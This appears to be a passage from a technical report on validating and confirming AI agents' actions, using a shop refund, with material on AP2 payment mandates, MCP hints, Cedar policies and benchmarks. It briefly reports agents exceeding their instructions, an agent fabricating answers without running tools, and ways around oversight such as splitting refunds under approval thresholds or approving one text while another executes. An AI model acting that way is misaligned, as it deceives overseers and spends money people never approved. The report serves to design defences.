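Sato also defines the warning in three inconsistent ways. Suppose an agent makes ten requests, declaring high confidence in five and low confidence in the other five. The rules allow all the high-confidence requests and deny three of the low-confidence ones. In Draft 05's explanation, the warning means that more than 40% of high-confidence requests ended in denial or referral to a person. Here that share is zero, so there should be no warning. The formula in the log entry instead divides all denials and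 referrals by the number of high-confidence requests, which gives 3/5, or 60%, and triggers a warning. The sentence that defines the trigger inverts this fraction, giving 5/3. An operator would have to choose a definition before they could interpret the warning.

It is safer for software to act on a low declared confidence than on a high one. If an agent falsely declares 0.3 and the software sends the refund to a manager, the manager loses some time, but a false 0.95 that lets the agent skip the manager can cost the shop money. Sato's `hem_urgency` already takes the safer approach, because an agent that sets it to `REQUIRED` gets a human decision even if the rules would have allowed the action.

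### Hints from the tool's author

A shop that writes its own refund tool knows what the tool does and can set `reversibility` accordingly. For someone else's tool, it may have only the author's description. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets authors attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations:

| Hint | What it indicates | If missing | For `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
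| `destructiveHint` | Its changes destroy something rather than add to it | Yes | Debatable |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Yes, if the call includes an idempotency key and the payment company supports it |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | Yes | Yes |

The second row is debatable because a refund adds a payment and deletes nothing. An honest author could answer no, even though the shop may never recover the money. The hint doesn't measure reversibility, so the shop shouldn't copy it into that field.

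The default for a missing hint is the worst case, but many servers provide no hints, and not all client software applies the defaults strictly. A server can also label a tool read-only when the tool deletes the user's files, so under the protocol, client software is supposed to treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a hint known to be untrustworthy.

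Even an accurate hint describes the tool, not the particular call. `issue_refund` has the same four hint values whether it refunds one cent or €4,800.00. A commitment record describes one action, so its fields can differ between these two refunds. The protocol's interest group on annotations has put runtime evaluation on its agenda, which might narrow this gap.

Model Context Protocol distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which software enforces. If a value is useful only when it is true, the project recommends enforcing it elsewhere, for example in the authorisation system. By that standard, most of the refund record should be a contract. The software has to pay the recorded amount and refuse to pay after the recorded expiry.

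The project also asks what client software would do differently because of each proposed hint. The same test is useful for the fields of a record, if it also covers what the auditor would do differently. `expires_at` passes because the software stops paying after that time, and `evidence_refs` passes because the accountant can follow the references. A `customer_mood` field would probably fail because neither the software nor the accountant would act on it.

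### Free text inside the record

Sato's declaration allows up to 1,500 characters of prose with each action. That prose could include another commitment. An agent might write "refunding the kettle and giving her 10% off her next order", and the validator would accept the sentence without detecting the discount. The prose could also contain personal data. Sato forbids this, but admits that checking the format can't guarantee compliance.

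Objects with no fixed fields have the same weakness. Microsoft's design requires typed events and rules out "raw dicts", meaning collections of arbitrary names and values, but its event includes a raw dict called `metadata` for details of the particular action. Those details might include the amount, which one developer could store as `amount` and another as `total_eur`.

Removing all free text would be too strict, because some cases don't fit the fields. The shop could allow one short `note`, mark it as unverified and keep software from acting on it. If staff keep finding the same kind of information in the notes, the shop can add a field for it. Similarly, people who want a new annotation in Model Context Protocol are advised to try it first as a custom field and propose it for everyone once it has proved useful.

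### How narrow the schema should be

A schema can be too narrow to describe a legitimate case. Suppose the shop owes the customer a refund of a €4.95 delivery fee, but the only refund action requires an `item`. The agent might enter "kettle" with 495 cents. The record would pass validation, and the accountant would later find a record of a kettle refund that never happened. Making `item` optional would fix this case, but would also let the agent leave it out when refunding the kettle.

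At the other extreme, a schema with only `action` and an open `details` object could describe any case but would check almost nothing.

The shop can avoid both problems by giving each type of action its own required fields. `refund_item` would need an item, `refund_delivery` would not, and a third type, `other`, would contain a note and always go to a person. The shop should watch how often agents use `other`, because frequent use suggests that an action type is missing or that agents find `other` easier than filling in the right form.

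JSON Schema can express these alternatives with keywords such as `oneOf`, which requires a record to match exactly one of several schemas. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has allowed tool schemas to use any keyword from the 2020-12 release of JSON Schema. Model providers' strict modes support fewer keywords, so it may be simpler to give the model a separate tool for each type of refund and use `oneOf` only in the shop's own validator.

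More types also give an agent more ways to choose the wrong one. It may struggle to decide between `refund_damaged_item` and `refund_faulty_item`, and the accountant may not care about the difference. A new type is worth adding when it needs different fields, a different limit or a different approver.

### When the schema changes

If the shop starts selling in yen, which has no smaller unit in everyday use, `amount_cents` becomes misleading. Someone could read 4800 as ¥4,800 or ¥48. The shop might rename the field `amount_minor`, meaning the currency's smallest unit, and change `schema_version` to 3.0. It should also keep the version 2.0 schema so the accountant can check the kettle refund against the schema that applied when the shop paid it.

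Adding even an optional field requires a new schema version. Version 2.0 sets `additionalProperties` to false, so an old validator will reject any record that contains the new field. Changing a field's meaning also requires a new version, even though the schema may look the same. If `item_in_warehouse` used to mean that someone had scanned the parcel and now means that someone has inspected the kettle, an accountant who doesn't know about the change will misread the older records.

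Sato's draft 04 records a successful comparison between action and declaration as `MATCHED`, but draft 05, from twenty days later, uses `MATCH`. A script that searched for `MATCHED` would find no successful comparisons in the newer logs. Neither draft gives the declaration a field for its own version.

MCP handles this more strictly. Under its July revision, each request includes the protocol version, which the two sides previously exchanged once at the start (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that doesn't support that version must refuse the request and list the versions it does support in the error message. The shop's validator could do the same with `schema_version`, so that it rejects an outdated agent before any money moves.

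## Confirmation before the action is carried out

A confirmation is a recorded yes, from someone with the authority to give it, to one exact commitment or to stated limits. In the kettle example, a manager has to approve the refund before the shop's software pays it. Her approval protects the shop only if it has four properties:

| A good confirmation | How the refund can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
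| Comes from someone entitled to give it | The customer writes "yes, go ahead", and the software counts this as permission to spend the shop's money |
| Covers exact content | The manager approves "the refund on order 1042", which has two items at the same price |
| Appears on a screen that the model doesn't write | The agent's message to the manager names the kettle, but the record names the lamp |
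| Expires | The manager approves on Monday, the payment fails, and a retry on Friday pays a customer who has since accepted a replacement |

Different people may be entitled to confirm different things. The customer knows which item she posted, so the agent should ask her about that, but only the shop can agree to pay.

### Approving one text and executing another

Suppose the agent asks the manager, "Kettle is back, OK to refund €48.00?" but the record it has submitted contains `"item": "lamp"`. She says yes, and the payment code finds an approval for the record and pays. The customer receives the correct amount, so nobody complains. But the shop's database now lists the lamp as refunded instead of the kettle, so a second request for the kettle would pass the check for earlier refunds and the shop would lose another €48.00.

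The record could also change after an honest approval, for example if a bug lets the agent resubmit it under the same number with a different amount. Binding the approval to a hash of the record prevents both problems:

1. The software completes every field of the record except `confirmation_ref` and computes a hash of the result.
2. An approval page, which ordinary code builds from the record's own fields, shows the manager "lamp, €48.00, order 1042".
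3. If she approves, the software stores her decision together with the hash.
4. Just before paying, the payment code computes the hash again from the record it is about to execute. It pays only if the two hashes match, the approval hasn't expired, and she had the authority to approve.

The stored approval could look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "confirmation_id": "conf-2207",
  "record_id": "cr-000731",
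  "record_hash": "sha256:7d1f...a94c",
  "decision": "approved",
  "approver_id": "manager-03",
  "approved_at": "2026-10-05T10:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-10-05T11:00:00Z"
}
```

The hash must leave out `confirmation_ref` because the software fills in that field only after the manager decides. The software must also write the record in exactly the same way each time, because putting `currency` before `amount_cents` would change the hash even though the refund is the same.

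Step 2 matters as much as the hash. If the page showed the agent's sentence about the kettle, the hash would tie the manager's approval to a lamp refund she never saw. It would also tie her approval to any field the page omits, so the page has to show everything that affects the payment.

### Roles and mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The most detailed public design for such confirmations is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. It covers purchases by AI agents, where the customer, the shop and the card company may have no reason to trust one another's software. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the work among five roles:

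| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase |
| Credential Provider | Holds the customer's payment details, as a digital wallet does, and releases them for an approved purchase |
| Merchant | Sets the price and fulfils the order |
| Merchant Payment Processor | Processes the payment for the merchant |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the customer what she is approving and obtains her consent |

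AP2's designers expect a language model to run the Shopping Agent and allow one to handle communication for the merchant, the processor and the Credential Provider, but they forbid one in the Trusted Surface. In every role, ordinary deterministic code must do the validation. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the designers require this because they assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions from an attacker. They therefore treat every agent, including the customer's own, as a possible attacker.

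One company can play several or all of the five roles. The Trusted Surface may be an ordinary screen inside the shopping agent's app, but then the company must prevent the agent from accessing the signing key. The surface can also belong to the customer's wallet, bank or phone. A shop that accepts the app's signature must trust each agent company separately, whereas a shop that accepts a bank's credential needs to trust only the bank, however many agents the customer uses.

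The customer's consent takes the form of a mandate, a signed object stating what an agent may buy or pay. A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a text and whether it has changed since. There are two types of mandate, and each has an open and a closed form:

| | Open: limits for a purchase not yet chosen | Closed: one exact purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the merchant | Which items and shops are acceptable | The final order |
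| Payment Mandate, for the Credential Provider, card network and processor | How much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card | The final amount, payee and card |

This separation lets the card network authorise €48.00 without learning that the payment is for a kettle. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the same merchant-signed order, so someone settling a dispute can later match the two mandates.

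### Buying a kettle with the customer present

Suppose the customer who returned the kettle wants another one, and asks a shopping agent on her phone to buy it. The shop has one for €48.00. With the customer there to approve the final order, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent puts the kettle in a cart, and the shop returns a signed order for one kettle at €48.00.
2. The agent selects one of her cards through the Credential Provider and prepares the contents of a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.
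3. The Trusted Surface displays the contents. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the Credential Provider, which checks it and returns a payment token limited to this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks the signature, compares the hash with its current order and starts the payment.
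6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order before processing the payment.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the shop raises the price to €52.00 after step 3, its new order has a different hash, and the check in step 5 fails. The customer would have to approve the new price.

According to AP2, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this confirmation flow, since the customer sees the final order anyway. AP2 is more useful when the customer isn't present.

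### Buying it while she is away

Now suppose the kettle costs €60.00 today, and the customer wants the agent to buy it if the total falls to €50.00 or less. The agent repeats the task back to her, the Trusted Surface shows her the limits, and she signs two open mandates. A simplified version of the open Payment Mandate, without the expiry and the agent's key, is:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
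  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 5000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "shop", "name": "The shop" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open Checkout Mandate" }
  ]
}
```

Four days later the price drops to €48.00. The agent obtains a signed order from the shop, prepares closed mandates for exactly that order, and signs them with its own key. It then presents the open and closed mandates together. The Credential Provider checks the amount and the payee, and the shop checks the items and the merchant. If the shop adds a €4.95 delivery fee, the payment fails because the limit applies to the total, which is now €52.95.

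The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open one, so nobody can attach it to a different set of limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task. In the documentation's sample, an agent has one hour to buy $199 trainers under a $200 limit. A customer waiting for a sale would need a mandate that lasts much longer.

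### How software evaluates the limits

Version 0.2 defines ten constraints. Two apply to the Checkout Mandate and eight to the Payment Mandate:

| Constraint | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The shop is on the list |
| Line items | The order contains exactly the required quantities of acceptable items |
| Amount range | The currency matches and the total is within the limits |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list |
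| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that initiates the payment is on the list |
| Execution date | The payment date is within the window |
| Reference | The payment belongs to the linked Checkout Mandate |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the limit |
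| Budget | Earlier payments plus this one don't exceed the total |

The line-items check is difficult when one item could meet more than one requirement. Suppose the customer wants two kettles, one that may be white or steel and one that must be white, and the agent orders one of each color. A simple program might match the white kettle to the first requirement, find only the steel one left for the second, and reject a valid order. AP2 suggests treating the check as a maximum-flow problem, in which software finds the most items it can match to requirements without using any item twice. Here it can match two, which equals both the number required and the number ordered, so the order passes. If the agent added a lamp, the order would have three items but still only two matches, so it would fail.

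The recurrence and budget checks also depend on earlier payments, so someone has to keep a running total. Under the definition of recurrence, the limit must be greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", but it is unclear whether these include the payment under review. If they don't, a limit of 12 allows a thirteenth payment.

Amounts have a similar problem. Amounts in the range are supposed to be whole numbers of cents, and $200.00 correctly appears as 20000 in the trainers example. But the example beside the definition has a maximum of `100.50`. The budget constraint accepts any number, and its example is `1000.00`. A developer who assumes cents throughout would treat that $1,000 budget as $10.

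If software doesn't recognise a constraint, it has to treat that constraint as failed. The resulting error can bring the customer back to approve the exact purchase, which is safer than ignoring a limit she set.

Some parts of a request don't fit any constraint. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A constraint can express the price limit, but none of the ten covers distance from a stage. The agent could list acceptable seats if it knew their identifiers in advance, or developers could define a new constraint. American Express faces the same difficulty with its planned protection against agent errors. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), customers may not be able to make a claim if they asked for something subjective, such as the "best" product.

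### Receipts and disputes

The shop has to return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects a Checkout Mandate, and the processor does the same for the Payment Mandate. Each receipt gives the result, the issuer, the time and a hash of the closed mandate. A checkout receipt also includes an order number if the checkout succeeded or an error code if it failed.

Suppose the kettle arrives and the customer says she never ordered it. Under AP2, whoever investigates the dispute has to:

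1. Verify the Checkout Mandate's signatures and limits, using the same rules as the shop.
2. Compute the hash of the signed order again.
3. Check that the checkout receipt refers to this closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate against the hash of the order.
5. Check that the payment receipt refers to this closed Payment Mandate.

If every step succeeds, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the customer and each company saw. The card network would still have to apply its own liability rules to decide who bears the loss.

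The claim about what the customer saw depends heavily on the Trusted Surface. In one of AP2's examples, a purchase through a digital wallet, the agent prepares a request with two parts. One is the text to display, including "USD 150.00" and a description of a pet rabbit, and the other is the mandates to sign, which give the amount as 15000 cents. A wallet that displayed the text and signed the mandates without comparing them would repeat the lamp mistake with a valid signature. The example isn't binding on developers, and the specification makes the surface responsible for displaying the mandates' contents. A wallet could avoid the mistake by building its display from the mandates themselves.

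An agent might also use an open mandate twice, for example by buying the same kettle from two approved shops. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again until it has received a rejection. The documentation makes the non-deterministic part of the agent, which an attacker could manipulate, responsible for enforcing this rule, although it suggests that deterministic code could check each closed mandate before the agent signs it. Credential Providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. This is a rather weak safeguard in a protocol that treats the agent as a possible attacker, so it would be safer for a Credential Provider to keep its own count of how often each open mandate is used.

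### What AP2 leaves out, and who uses it

AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the customer wants, how one shopping agent delegates to another, how long companies must keep the evidence for a dispute, or how others can retrieve it. Neither type of mandate covers refunds, so the shop in the kettle example would need its own system for approving them.

Older accounts use the first version's names for the mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an Intent Mandate that sets rules in advance and a Cart Mandate that the agent generates later. These correspond roughly to the open and closed Checkout Mandates, respectively.

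According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on 28 April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop it further. The group also has Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what customers approved, which Mastercard developed with Google. Version 0.2 is still the version in AP2's documentation.

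There is little evidence of real purchases through AP2, whose sample agents use mock payment companies. Mastercard has gone further with Verifiable Intent. In a test described in The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, an agent bought a real cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had given in advance. American Express's comparable framework, Intent Intelligence, had no live integrations when the company published it on 13 October, according to ABC Money. EMVCo, the body responsible for the technical specifications for card payments, is still seeking comments on its own draft framework.

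Many customers may not want to delegate the last step anyway. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

### Whether τ-bench detects a skipped confirmation

Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra published τ-bench in 2024 to test customer-service agents on tasks much like the kettle refund. The agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model, and can read and change the database of an online shop or an airline. A written policy requires the agent to list the details of any action that changes the database and get an explicit yes before carrying it out.

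At the end of the conversation, software checks that the database is in the correct state and that the agent's replies contained any information the task required. An agent that refunds the lamp fails because this leaves the database in the wrong state, even if its replies were polite.

The benchmark measures reliability with a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

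$$
\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}
$$

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose an agent completes the kettle refund correctly in six of eight trials. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. Its pass^4 is 15/70, about 21%, because only 15 of the 70 possible groups of four trials contain no failure. This is a sensible measure for a shop, which has to handle every customer correctly and can't pick the best of several attempts. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in 2024, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

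τ²-bench, a successor from 2025, added a telecoms company whose customers also have tools, so the agent has to guide them through steps such as changing a phone setting. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting a score of 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telecoms tasks, which leaves little room to distinguish later models.

None of these scores shows that an agent asks before it acts. In one run of the kettle refund, the agent might list the item and amount, wait for the customer to agree, and then issue the refund. In another, it might issue the refund immediately. Both runs pass because the final database is identical. Skipping the question affects the score only if asking would have changed the result, for example because the customer would have corrected "lamp" to "kettle", and even then the scorer detects only the wrong item.

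Comparing final states can also penalise reasonable behaviour. To pass one τ²-bench airline task, an agent had to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had found a way to change the flight within the written policy, by upgrading the ticket first. The benchmark marked this as a failure because the database didn't match the expected one.

To test confirmation properly, the scorer would also have to check the transcript. For each call that changes the database, it would look for an earlier message with the same details, followed by a yes from the user, which requires some interpretation of free text. An operator can avoid this by making the refund tool reject any call without a matching stored approval, so that enforcement no longer depends on the agent remembering the rule.

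### How often to ask

Asking a person to confirm every action lets her catch mistakes, but only if she reads each request. A threshold reduces the number of requests. The shop could pay refunds up to €100.00 automatically and send larger ones to a manager, but then nobody would review the kettle refund, and an agent could split a large refund into smaller ones that stay under the threshold. A person can also set limits once in advance, as in an open mandate, and have software check each action against them. The agent can still make a poor choice within those limits. A mandate for up to twelve monthly payments of €50.00 could cost the customer up to €600.00 unless she also sets a lower budget.

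These methods work better together. The shop could let the agent refund returned items automatically up to a daily total, and require a manager's approval only when a refund would exceed that total or the warehouse has no record of the return. She would then review only the unusual cases, where her judgement is most useful.

The argument for asking less often is that people who see many harmless requests begin to accept them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST gave a similar warning about "consent exhaustion" but offered no measurement of it.

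Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs many commands or edits files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. That is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. If 7 of every 100 requests were harmful, the acceptance rate would be 93% whether users rejected exactly those 7 or rejected 7 harmless ones and accepted all the harmful ones. The important figure is how many harmful requests users accept, and measuring it would require planting some.

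Experienced users also turn the prompts off more often. Anthropic's earlier study of agent use found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so they may have been supervising differently rather than paying less attention.

Older research on browser warnings suggests that fatigue isn't inevitable. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of security certificate warnings, which were often false alarms, but fewer than a quarter of malware warnings. Firefox users clicked through only a third of certificate warnings. People seem to pay more attention when a warning is usually right and its design makes it harder to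 dismiss.

### What current agents do

AI companies have responded by having their agents ask about fewer actions. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can use. The agent needs approval mainly to go beyond those limits. Anthropic said sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

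Anthropic has also added an automatic mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. In the company's own test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The sample is small, and a tired person might do worse. But an auditor should not count the second model's approval as a confirmation, because the user did not give it.

In agents that use websites, the model usually decides whether to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI trained Operator, the browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask before consequential steps such as placing an order. In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked in about 92% of the cases where it should have, though later models may do better.

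Elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for a tool's server to send the user a question. The server sends a message and a simple schema for the answer, and the client (the application the user is working in) displays them as a form. The user can accept, decline or dismiss it. The shop's refund server could use elicitation to show "Refund kettle, €48.00, order 1042?" so that the agent doesn't write the question.

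An accepted form is weaker evidence than a signed mandate. The server receives only the client's report of an acceptance, which doesn't prove that a person gave it. Elicitation also doesn't tie the answer to the tool call. The shop can add that link by building the elicitation message from the commitment record and storing the record's hash with the reply, but it would need a separate login to establish that the person who accepted was a manager.

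## What validators can and cannot check

A validator can reject a commitment record only by comparing it with something, so the errors it catches depend on the data it can reach. A shop can arrange its checks in six layers:

| Layer | What the software checks | What it needs besides the record |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text is readable JSON | Nothing |
| Schema | Fields, types and values are as declared | The schema |
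| Consistency | The fields agree with one another | Rules that relate the fields |
| Current state | The record agrees with the shop's data | Orders, past refunds and the warehouse log |
| Authority and policy | This agent may take this action | The agent's verified identity and the policy |
| The request | The record matches what the customer asked for | Her messages, or a form she filled in |

The sequence of checks matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, software can't look up an order number in text it can't read. The right response to a failure also depends on the layer. The shop can return a formatting error to the model for another try, but a refund over the agent's limit should go to a manager.

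### Five faulty refunds

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to €100.00 without a manager's approval. Four of the faulty records below are for the customer who wrote "the kettle went back last week, where's my money?" The coffee machine record is for a different customer, who did return the machine.

| Faulty refund | Layer that rejects it | What the validator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle, with the amount as the text `"4800"` | Schema | The value's type with the declared type |
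| Kettle, €480.00 | Current state | The amount with the order's total of €96.00 |
| Kettle, €48.00, after a colleague refunded it by hand | Current state | The item with past refunds |
| Coffee machine, €180.00 | Authority and policy | The amount with the agent's limit |
| Lamp, €48.00 | The request | The item with the customer's message |

Parsing stops none of the five, but careless parsing can make every later check unreliable. According to Wright and Andrews, JSON Schema leaves the behaviour undefined when an object repeats a key. If the agent writes `amount_cents` twice, first as 4800 and then as 48000, the validator might read the first value while the payment code reads the second. The shop can prevent this by rejecting repeated keys, or by parsing the text once and passing the same parsed object to every later step.

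The consistency layer doesn't stop any of the five either. It would catch a record whose `expires_at` is earlier than its `created_at`. It could also catch the €480.00 refund if the record included the order total. The shop's software would have to supply that total, because a model that had misread the price could put the same mistake in both fields.

The €480.00 refund also exceeds the agent's limit. If the policy check ran first, the shop would send the refund to a manager, who might take it for a genuine large refund and approve it. Checking the order total first shows that it is a mistake.

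If two refund requests for the kettle arrive together, both checks may find no earlier refund, and the shop will pay twice. To prevent this, the database has to lock the order from the check until the payment, or both requests have to carry the same idempotency key.

Everything in the coffee machine's record is true. The customer returned the machine, it cost €180.00, and nobody has refunded it yet, but the agent isn't allowed to refund that much.

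The hardest case is a refund record that names the lamp when the customer returned the kettle. The lamp is on the order, it cost €48.00, nobody has refunded it, and the amount is within the limit. If the warehouse log names the kettle, a check against the log will stop the refund. But if the warehouse records only the order number on each returned parcel, the record passes every check except a comparison with the customer's message. That message is free text, so a person or a model has to interpret it. If the customer had selected the kettle on a returns form, ordinary code could compare that selection with `item`.

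### Why a schema pass is not authorisation

A schema applies the same rules to every caller. It can limit an amount, but it can't set one limit for a support agent and another for a manager, because the caller's identity isn't among the arguments the model fills in. Shapiro and colleagues list unsafe authorisation among the risks that schema validation doesn't address.

Companies often put these rules in a policy engine, which is software that determines whether a particular caller may take a particular action. Amazon's cloud business released one for AI agents on 3 March 2026, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. It intercepts each tool call at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and evaluates the call against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. The shop's refund rule could look like this, with the gateway's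 identifier shortened:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "support-agent-07" &&
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

The rule permits `support-agent-07` to call the refund tool through the shop's gateway if the refund is in euros and is at most €100.00. The username comes from the agent's credential, not from the model.

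According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine denies any call that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. During a fraud investigation, the shop could add one rule that forbids all refunds without changing the others.

AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a refund tool whose schema requires only a whole-number `amount`. A separate rule permits amounts under $1,000. Requests for $500 and $2,000 both fit the schema, but the engine allows only the first. A request for −$500 would pass both checks because neither sets a lower bound, and the refund code would then determine the outcome.

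AWS builds each authorisation request from the caller's identity, the tool's name, the gateway and the arguments. The engine can't check past refunds or the customer's message because the request doesn't include them, so the rule above would permit both the repeated kettle refund and the lamp refund. It would also permit two refunds of €90.00 for the coffee machine, so the shop still needs to keep its own running total of refunds.

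Like Stack Overflow, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the model as untrusted, so the policy engine runs outside the agent's code.

### How often valid records are wrong

In Shapiro and colleagues' benchmark, the scorer flagged 54% of schema-valid outputs on the invoice task, one of five business tasks. They ran each task through six Python implementations, all using GPT-4o mini. Five used libraries for building on language models (PydanticAI, LangGraph, DSPy, CrewAI and Agno), and the sixth, the plain SDK, called the model provider's own library directly.

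The benchmark used 100 invented cases for extraction and 50 for each of the other tasks. Every implementation attempted every case three times, which produced 5,400 outputs, or rows. The benchmark checked each output against the schema instead of relying on the library's report of success. Overall, 68.4% of the outputs fit the schema. The mean quality of all outputs, including the invalid ones, was 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1.

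| Task | Outputs that fit the schema | Of those, flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a policy | 609 of 900 | 370 (61%) |
| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 of 1,800 | 642 (54%) |
| Routing a support request | 551 of 900 | 175 (32%) |
| Writing a database query | 600 of 900 | 94 (16%) |
| Summarising a report | 737 of 900 | 9 (1%) |
| All five | 3,691 of 5,400 | 1,290 (35%) |

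As with the invoices, the flags are candidates for review, not confirmed errors. The tasks also had different scorers, which may explain some of the gap between 61% and 1%. The database query scorer ran each query and compared the results with the correct ones, while the summary scorer looked for facts from the source and penalised unsupported content.

The results for the implementations fall into two groups:

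| Implementation | Fit the schema | Mean quality | Quality divided by share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100.0% | 0.940 | 0.94 |
| PydanticAI | 100.0% | 0.935 | 0.94 |
| DSPy | 99.8% | 0.911 | 0.91 |
| Plain SDK | 38.8% | 0.367 | 0.95 |
| Agno | 38.8% | 0.365 | 0.94 |
| CrewAI | 32.8% | 0.308 | 0.94 |

The last column estimates the quality of the valid outputs alone, assuming invalid ones scored zero. That assumption fits CrewAI's result for support requests, where no output was valid and mean quality was zero. By this estimate, all six implementations produced valid records of about the same quality but differed in how often they produced them.

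Even that difference may have little to do with the libraries. On three of the five tasks, exactly 33.3% of the plain SDK's outputs were valid. The study counts failed calls as invalid, so this figure would result if one of the three attempts at each case worked and the other two failed for a technical reason. In a smaller pilot with five cases per task, all of the plain SDK's outputs were valid. Shapiro and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but they warn against crediting the gap to any library's features, so the table is a poor basis for choosing a library.

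The study also tested validators that checked more than the schema. With PydanticAI, adding them raised mean quality from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on support requests, but left it at 0.867 on database queries. The test had only 15 cases per task. Still, the result for queries isn't surprising, because a validator can confirm that a query only reads data and runs without error even when the query answers a different question from the one asked.

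### What one wrong argument does

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) presents a deterministic validator for agents' tool calls and uses it to re-score 33,583 logged runs by 13 agents. The agents worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The validator checks whether the agent called the right tools, whether the executed arguments and any changes to stored data were correct, and whether the values in the final answer came from the right tool results.

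That last check changed some scores a lot. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for words shared with a reference text, and 5.6% under the validator. It executed no tool in 94% of those runs. It wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the surrounding software accepted the answer without running the call. Many of its answers contained the right city or event, but the rest was made up.

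In the experiment closest to the lamp refund, Gurram's software replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but schema-valid value, such as Manchester instead of London or another patient's number. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the odd result and repeat the call with the right value.

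This shows how much damage a valid but wrong argument does, not how often agents write one. The error rates were high partly because the models never received the tools' argument schemas and often had to guess field names. When Gurram supplied the schemas in a later run, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The models are now old, and the validator scored finished runs without blocking anything.

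Gurram's validator also had the advantage of working on tasks that a program had generated from templates, so Gurram could write a parser for each of 38 templates to extract the right city, date or patient from the question. A live shop can't do this because its customers don't write from templates. A returns form gives the shop similar structure, but customers have to fill it in.

### A second model as judge

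For free-text requests, the shop could have a second model read the conversation and approve or reject the refund. But this would reintroduce the interpretation that the structured record was meant to remove. The second model might interpret the same message differently on another run, or after someone rewords its prompt.

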